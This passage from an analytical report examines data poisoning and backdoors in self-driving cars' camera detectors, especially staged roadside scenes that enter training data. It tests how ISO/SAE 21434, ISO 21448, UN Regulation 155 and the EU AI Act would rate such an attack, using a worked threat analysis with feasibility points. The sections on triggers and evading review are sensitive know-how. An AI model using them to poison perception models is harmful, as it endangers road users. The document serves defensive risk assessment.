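Tests with objects similar to a possible trigger could expose a backdoor even if nobody knows the exact trigger. In the experiment with the delivery rider, the model poisoned at 5% also failed to predict a rider in blue clothes in 34% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 40%. The clean model missed the yellow-helmeted rider in 19%. This comparison is rough because the researchers give no figures for the clean model with the other two objects. Still, a developer who tested many kinds of rider might notice such a rise. Attackers can narrow the backdoor by training on counterexamples, as Chen and colleagues did, but this takes more poisoned data and more control over it.

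Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend auditing every production model for backdoors. Because no detection method is reliable, they suggest running several that rest on different assumptions. The auditor should be an independent third party with confidential access to the model's internals.

### The record of real incidents

Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no real case of poisoning as of 2024. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 survey, lists data poisoning as one of eight types of attack. To show that vision systems are fragile, it cites two accidents, a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and an Uber car's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona, but it attributes neither to an attacker. Liao and colleagues cite a fatal crash of a Xiaomi SU7 on a Chinese highway when they discuss the reliability of lane detection, but they don't claim that anyone had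 tampered with the car's model. None of these publications is based on a systematic search for incidents, so the absence of reported cases is well supported only up to 2024.

A successful attack might also never be recorded as an attack. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, people generally assume that failures of vision systems on the road have innocent causes, and many AI engineers regard inputs designed to fool a model as a performance problem rather than a security problem. An investigator who examined a crash caused by a backdoor would find that the car had misread a lane near two cones. To recognise the attack, the investigator would have to reproduce the error with similar cones and the same model version, then find the poisoned clips in the training data.

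## ISO/SAE 21434 and vehicle regulations: whether a staged scene counts as an attack

An investigator who suspects that someone deliberately caused a car to misread a lane or brake needlessly has to take the case to the manufacturer's cybersecurity engineers. ISO 21448 assigns attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO and the engineering association SAE International published in August 2021. That standard's definitions are broad enough to cover a billboard that someone puts up to mislead cars. But the training set that such an attacker wants to change is outside the vehicle, and the standard covers it only indirectly.

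### What the standard counts as an attack

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, from concept to decommissioning. The free preview stops at the third definition. The fullest free account of the rest is an unofficial transcription on Vicky's Page, a student's website. It agrees with the preview where the two overlap, but anyone relying on a particular clause should check it against the paid standard.

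According to the transcription, an item is a component or set of components that implements a vehicle-level function, such as braking. An asset is an object that has value or contributes to value, a definition that also appears in the preview. Assets have cybersecurity properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Losing one of these properties can lead to a damage scenario, an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. A threat scenario is a potential cause of that loss, and an attack path is a set of deliberate actions that realises the threat scenario.

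None of these definitions mentions a network or a break-in. Renting a hoarding and putting up a life-size photograph of the back of a lorry is a set of deliberate actions. The definition of a vulnerability is just as wide: a weakness that an attack path can exploit, where a weakness is any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A detector that mistakes a photograph for a lorry has such a characteristic. The narrow reading of ISO 21448, under which the billboard exploits no "vehicle security vulnerability", gives that phrase a narrower meaning than ISO/SAE 21434 does.

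Integrity is the harder part of the argument. Security engineers usually take a loss of integrity to mean an unauthorised change. When the billboard makes a car brake, the camera has correctly recorded what was there. If the recording later enters the training set, the developer's own staff add it with a correct label, and the developer signs the resulting model. An analyst could argue that the model has lost its integrity because an outsider determined part of what it learned. The transcribed definition allows this reading, since it lists the three properties only as examples. But an analyst who used the ordinary meaning would find no compromised property and could stop there.

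### Whether training data belongs to the item

Clause 4 of the transcription describes an item as the electronic equipment and software in a vehicle that realise a function. The trained model in the car is therefore part of the item, but its training images, the labelling program and the computers that trained it are not. The clause adds that systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, can be considered but are not in scope. ISO/SAE describe Clause 4 as informational, but the formal scope in Clause 1 leads to the same result because it covers systems "in road vehicles", including their interfaces.

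The training set can still be an asset, since the definition of an asset has no such boundary. Vicky's Page also gives several requirements that a manufacturer could apply to the training set.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the manufacturer has to describe the item's operational environment, meaning the surroundings it interacts with, where relevant to cybersecurity. The description includes the manufacturer's assumptions, and the transcribed example is that the authorities issuing digital certificates are properly managed. A manufacturer could likewise assume that its training data is properly managed. If it accepted a risk because of that assumption, it would have to record a cybersecurity claim, which then falls under continual monitoring. It could also set a requirement on the environment, for example that only clips of checked origin may enter the training set. Such requirements apply outside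 the item, but the manufacturer includes them when it validates the item.

ISO/SAE 21434 also requires the management of any tool that can influence the item's cybersecurity, which would seem to include training and labelling software. The suggested controls are access control, authentication and protection against unintended use. None of these would prevent an authorised employee from adding a staged clip in good faith.

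Updates have to follow the standard, and a planned modification of an existing component calls for a reuse analysis, which identifies the documents the modification affects, including the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Changes to calibration data count as modifications if they affect how the function behaves, so the new parameters of a retrained network almost certainly count too. Each new model should therefore prompt a review of the TARA, but that review would reveal a staged scene only if the analysts looked at where the new training data came from.

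### What continual monitoring would notice

Clause 8 covers activities that continue throughout the vehicle's life. ISO/SAE summarise it as providing information for ongoing risk assessments and managing vulnerabilities until the end of cybersecurity support. According to the transcription, the manufacturer selects sources of information, such as researchers, suppliers, customers and government bodies, and sorts what arrives by set criteria. The standard calls these criteria triggers, a term unrelated to backdoor triggers. Information that is relevant to an item becomes a cybersecurity event. Engineers then assess whether the event reveals a weakness, whether an attacker could exploit it, and how to respond.

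ISO/SAE 21434 lists information from the field, such as repair information and consumer usage, as an optional input to cybersecurity monitoring. This could include recordings from field monitoring under ISO 21448. The suggested criteria for sorting the information are keywords, configuration references and the names of components or suppliers. These suit a report of a published flaw in a radio chip, but a clip of a car braking at a bend contains none of them unless an engineer has already added a note suggesting an attack.

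Engineers may also drop a weakness at this stage. In one transcribed example, they can decline to treat it as a vulnerability if the feasibility of exploiting it is rated very low, but they must give a rationale. Whether the manufacturer pursues the billboard further can therefore depend on that rating.

### A TARA for the deliberate billboard

Clause 15 breaks the TARA into identifying assets, identifying threat scenarios, rating impact, analysing attack paths, rating their feasibility, determining a risk value and deciding on treatment. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) notes that the standard specifies steps and required results but no concrete method.

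Suppose the lorry in the photograph has a distinctive marking on its rear doors. Cars brake, and the manufacturer correctly labels the recordings as a picture with no vehicle ahead and trains on them. The attacker hopes that the new detector will treat anything with that marking as a picture, including a real lorry. A manufacturer that anticipated this could write the following entries:

| Step | Entry |
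|---|---|
| Item | Emergency braking, including the camera's object detector |
| Asset and property | Integrity of the detector in the car; the training set as an external asset |
| Damage scenario | The car drives into a stationary lorry that the detector has taken for a picture |
| Threat scenario | Recordings of a staged scene enter the training set and teach the detector to ignore marked vehicles |
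| Impact | Severe |

ISO/SAE 21434 rates impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Its safety ratings follow the severity classes of ISO 26262. A car that hits a lorry at highway speed may kill people, so "severe" is the natural rating.

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes three approaches that the standard suggests for rating feasibility. The first adds up points for the effort an attack takes. The second uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate vulnerabilities. The third considers only the attack vector, the way the attacker reaches the target. *Risk Assessment Graphs* reproduces example points for the first approach from Annex G, which is informative. Up to 13 points mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies the example points to two attack paths. The level chosen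 for each factor is a judgement that another analyst might make differently.

| Factor | Break into the developer's data storage | Stage the billboard, counting only working time | Stage the billboard, counting the wait for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
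| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 38 | 14 | 27 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Very low |
| Risk value for severe impact | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Risk values run from 1 to 5. The values in the last row come from the example matrix in the standard's informative part, where severe impact gives 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high. Companies may use their own matrix or a formula.

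The billboard's rating depends mostly on whether the months between the staging and the release of a retrained model count as elapsed time. ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation method behind the five factors, covers the time an attacker needs to find a weakness, develop an attack and sustain the effort of mounting it. An attacker who has taken the photograph down and is waiting makes no effort, which favours the middle column. The standard's factors fit attacks that take effect when the attacker acts, but a poisoned training set takes effect much later.

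Small changes in the assumptions also change the rating in the middle column. If the attacker needs only proficiency instead of expertise, the total falls to 11, feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5. If the attack requires confidential knowledge of the upload rules, the total rises to 21, feasibility becomes low and the risk value falls to 3. A manufacturer that publishes detailed accounts of how it selects clips therefore raises its own risk rating.

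A simulated attack shows how much the knowledge factor matters. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attacker who falsifies a car's measured position in its lane. The attacker has no design data and learns the normal signals by recording traffic on the car's internal network. The car drifted up to 1.25 metres from its path, where the margin to the lane edge was 0.9 metres. The attack did about as much damage as one that used knowledge of the design, but it needed 13 fewer points, which raised its feasibility from low to high. Someone with a billboard needs even less access but also controls much less.

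The points measure the effort an attack takes, but ISO/SAE 21434 defines feasibility as the ease of "successfully carrying out" the actions. No published experiment has taken a physical staged scene through a fleet's selection, labelling and retraining to a fault in a car, so nobody knows how often such an attack would succeed. An analyst could therefore defensibly rate the path's feasibility one level lower, provided the TARA records the reason and someone reviews it when new experiments appear.

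The same billboard also needs an entry for its immediate effect, because cars brake hard in front of the photograph and the vehicle behind may hit them. The transcription gives a nearly identical damage scenario as an example, a rear-end collision after unintended full braking at high speed, though there the asset is the braking function's data communication. Staging a photograph for this purpose might take a week (1 point) and proficient skills (3), with public knowledge (0), an easy window of opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). The total of 5 points means high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

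The quickest way to reduce this immediate risk is to train the detector on the clips, but that exposes it to poisoning. The manufacturer could avoid the conflict by requiring radar to confirm an obstacle, or by training on its own photographs of a different lorry.

The standard lets a manufacturer avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk from each threat scenario. For the poisoning path, the manufacturer could avoid the risk by never training on clips of that billboard. It could reduce the risk by limiting the clips accepted from one place and by testing the new detector on real vehicles that carry the marking. Sharing the risk through insurance would not make the detector safer. A manufacturer that retained the risk would have to record its reasons in a cybersecurity claim and monitor whether they still held.

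### When the analyst considers only network access

An analyst who lists only attacks through a computer network will include the break-in and omit the billboard, which gives the poisoning scenario a risk value of 2 instead of 4. For a threat scenario with several attack paths, the suggested rating in the transcription is the highest of their feasibility ratings, so omitting one path can lower the risk value.

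The attack-vector approach can go wrong in the opposite way. Annex G's example rates feasibility as high for attacks over a network, medium for those from an adjacent network, low for local access and very low for physical access. The break-in would therefore rate high, while the billboard would probably count as physical and rate very low. But CVSS reserves "physical" for an attacker who touches or manipulates the vulnerable component. A photograph that a camera sees from 100 metres away fits none of the four categories, so an analyst should rate this path with points instead. The standard recommends the attack-vector approach mainly for early development, when engineers lack information about specific attack paths.

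Tools can reproduce the omission. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) describes software that automatically calculates feasibility and risk from a system model that engineers have to supply. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) combines STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tools for relying on static threat libraries and use language models instead. STRIDE includes tampering, which should prompt an analyst to ask who can change the training set, but the analyst still has to decide whether that includes people at the roadside.

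### UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a model of vehicle. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. According to ud din and Ahmed, it requires the manufacturer to demonstrate a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the time after production.

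The regulation covers back-end servers, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out of scope. Annex 5 lists threats that every risk assessment has to consider, and the first group concerns servers. Attackers may attack vehicles through a server, disrupt its services or obtain the data it holds. Examples include staff who abuse their privileges and outsiders who gain access over the internet. The annex also lists security controls for servers. A manufacturer therefore has to consider the server that receives its clips. But these threats all involve access to the server, so the controls would not keep out a genuine clip of a staged scene.

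Two other entries come closer. One mentions interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The other, under physical manipulation, includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to mislead a sensor on the gearbox. A photograph in front of a camera also manipulates what a sensor collects, but it is beside the road rather than on the car like the magnet, and the entry is listed among manipulations of the vehicle's hardware. The annex does not name staged scenes or training data, so someone would have to argue that the entry extends to such a photograph.

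But the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the list, and the vehicle's interactions with external systems. An approval authority could use this wording to ask how a manufacturer protects its training data against staged scenes, and the manufacturer could not avoid the question by replying that the annex omits such scenes.

The regulation's monitoring requirements are more specific than those in the transcribed Clause 8. The manufacturer must be able to detect and analyse threats, vulnerabilities and attacks from vehicle data and logs, within the limits of privacy law. At least once a year, it must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, to the authority. Clips from a fleet are vehicle data, but if the manufacturer files them as ordinary perception mistakes, the report will contain nothing about them.

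### In-service monitoring and reporting

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its in-service reporting rules require manufacturers to notify the authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay and to report within one month certain other occurrences that they need to remedy. Manufacturers must also report every year on the system's performance in the field, showing that it still performs as it did in the assessment before approval and that they have addressed any significant new problems.

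Because these rules concern what the vehicle did, a manufacturer may have to report a car that brakes for a photograph, whoever put the photograph up. The report helps an authority discover the hazard. But a manufacturer that has to show quickly how it solved the problem has a reason to retrain on the most readily available clips. An authority could counter this by asking where the data for the remedy came from, since the manufacturer has to explain the remedy anyway.

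EU market surveillance is a second check. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, newer rules set requirements for a range of operating conditions and let authorities retest production vehicles against them. Retesting, like the manufacturer's own validation, would miss a backdoor unless a test vehicle happened to carry the marking.

The UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, has also been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems that would apply beyond the EU. Its work programme scheduled a vote for June 2026. The preparatory guidelines combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests before approval, and monitoring and reporting in service. Manufacturers should check the outcome of the vote, the final wording and the date of entry into force in UN records before relying on any clause.

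### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of these laws, only the AI Act names data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning). The article does not specify how the attacker reaches the data, so a staged scene fits its wording better than that of UN Regulation 155.

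The article also covers feedback loops, in which a system's possibly biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A car whose parameters stay fixed between updates arguably does not continue to learn, even if its recordings help train the next version. The rule on data poisoning has no such condition and would cover both designs.

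But Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of its articles apply to AI systems in products under those laws. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. Carmakers will have a duty under this route to guard against data poisoning only once those rules include one.

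The date when the high-risk requirements take effect therefore matters less for cars than for most products. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date by itself makes Article 15 binding on type-approved cars.

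It is also unclear which parts of a car are "safety components". Writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that EU machinery law uses the term for parts that a product can function without, such as an emergency stop. But nearly every safety-relevant part of a self-driving car is necessary for driving. They argue that the perception, planning and other AI layers should count as safety components anyway, because their failure can cause death, and they want the law to specify which systems qualify.

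### Security, SOTIF or both

The argument for giving staged scenes to security engineers is that an attacker is involved. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* treats data, model and input as three attack surfaces of a vehicle's vision system and analyses poisoning by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Security engineers also consider how an attacker would respond to a countermeasure, for example by using twenty places to get around a limit on clips per place. However, they usually work from reports of technical flaws, and someone else sees the braking first. Nearly all suspicious scenes will also turn out not to be staged, so a security team that received every odd clip would spend most of its time reviewing ordinary objects such as billboards.

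People who would leave the matter to SOTIF engineers can argue that the detector's weakness is the same whoever put up the photograph, and that fixing it protects against both accidents and malice. The published scope of ISO 21448 partly supports them, because it includes communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, if this can lead to safety hazards. A new model sent over the air is arguably such communication.

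But SOTIF methods estimate how often a dangerous condition occurs, and an attacker can change that rate. ISO gives the example of deriving an acceptable rate of one accident per X kilometres from traffic statistics. Suppose the manufacturer accepts the rate in the earlier example, in which a combination of sign, light and road misleads a car once in 10 million kilometres. If someone recreates the combination on a road where 200 of the manufacturer's cars pass each day, the fleet meets it as often in one day as it otherwise would in 2 billion kilometres. The original estimate no longer applies, because it assumed the combination occurs only by chance. Retraining on the staged clips would be a second error, because SOTIF analysis does not consider what an attacker gains from it.

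Dividing the work seems the better solution, and the transcribed text of ISO/SAE 21434 provides a basis for it. The manufacturer must identify disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and set up communication channels with them, for example to exchange threat scenarios and hazards. The transcription gives information technology security, functional safety and privacy as examples but not SOTIF, though the list is not exhaustive.

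The channel between SOTIF and security engineers needs a rule for when one team passes a case to the other. A workable rule would use facts that both teams can check, such as whether several clips come from one place or whether the object was absent from earlier recordings there. Asking SOTIF engineers to refer suspicious scenes would fail, because a well-staged scene does not look suspicious. SOTIF engineers would remain responsible for the hazard and could restrict the function immediately. Security engineers would decide whether the clips may enter the training set, and could exclude them without proving bad intent.

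Every referral delays a remedy that may prevent real accidents, and a strict rule would refer many innocent scenes. The rule should therefore apply only to the clips that a developer is about to train on, which are far fewer than the clips it collects. An attacker who staged one clip at each of many places might still avoid referral.

### Joint analyses and standards in preparation

For over a decade, researchers have proposed ways to combine safety and security analysis. SAHARA (Macher and colleagues, 2015) rates threats by the attacker's resources, the know-how required and the severity of the consequences, and passes those that endanger safety to the safety engineers. STPA-SafeSec (Friedberg and colleagues, 2017) identifies unsafe control actions and then their accidental and deliberate causes. ISO 26262 has had an informative annex on the interaction between functional safety and cybersecurity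 since 2018. ISO/TR 4804 (2020), which the transcribed Clause 4 of ISO/SAE 21434 mentions, covers both safety and cybersecurity of automated driving.

SAHARA passes cases from security to safety. A staged scene usually has to go the other way, because it reaches the company as a safety finding and raises a security question only when someone wants to train on it. STPA-SafeSec handles this direction better, since an analyst who starts from "the car fails to brake for a lorry" can list a poisoned training set as one cause. The analyst would then have to treat retraining as part of the controlled system, although it happens outside the car.

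ud din and Ahmed propose a change to the risk value itself. In their simulation, the usual calculation gave the stealthy attack the same maximum value as four conventional ones, although their detectors raised an alarm at most 2.4% of the time during the stealthy attack and 66% to 100% of the time during the conventional ones. They add the measured detection rate to the calculation. For staged scenes, a developer could measure how often its reviewers notice planted clips, by inserting some harmless ones of its own. A low rate would raise the risk value even if the attack's feasibility stayed the same.

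*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to TARA, lists ISO/SAE PAS 8475 as "under publication". The PAS's title covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, and SAE International's *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* also lists "Target Attack Feasibility" as a possible addition to ISO/SAE 21434. Judging by the name, manufacturers would set a target for how hard an attack must be. How waiting time is counted would then matter even more, because it could decide whether a design without any check on training data meets the target. ISO/SAE 21434 may also change, since the British Standards Institution's catalogue entry for it, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), gives its status as "Current, Under Review". ISO 21448 is under revision too, so the two groups could settle how to treat a staged scene in both documents, for instance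 by adding a deliberately staged billboard to the examples in each and stating which team decides about the recordings.
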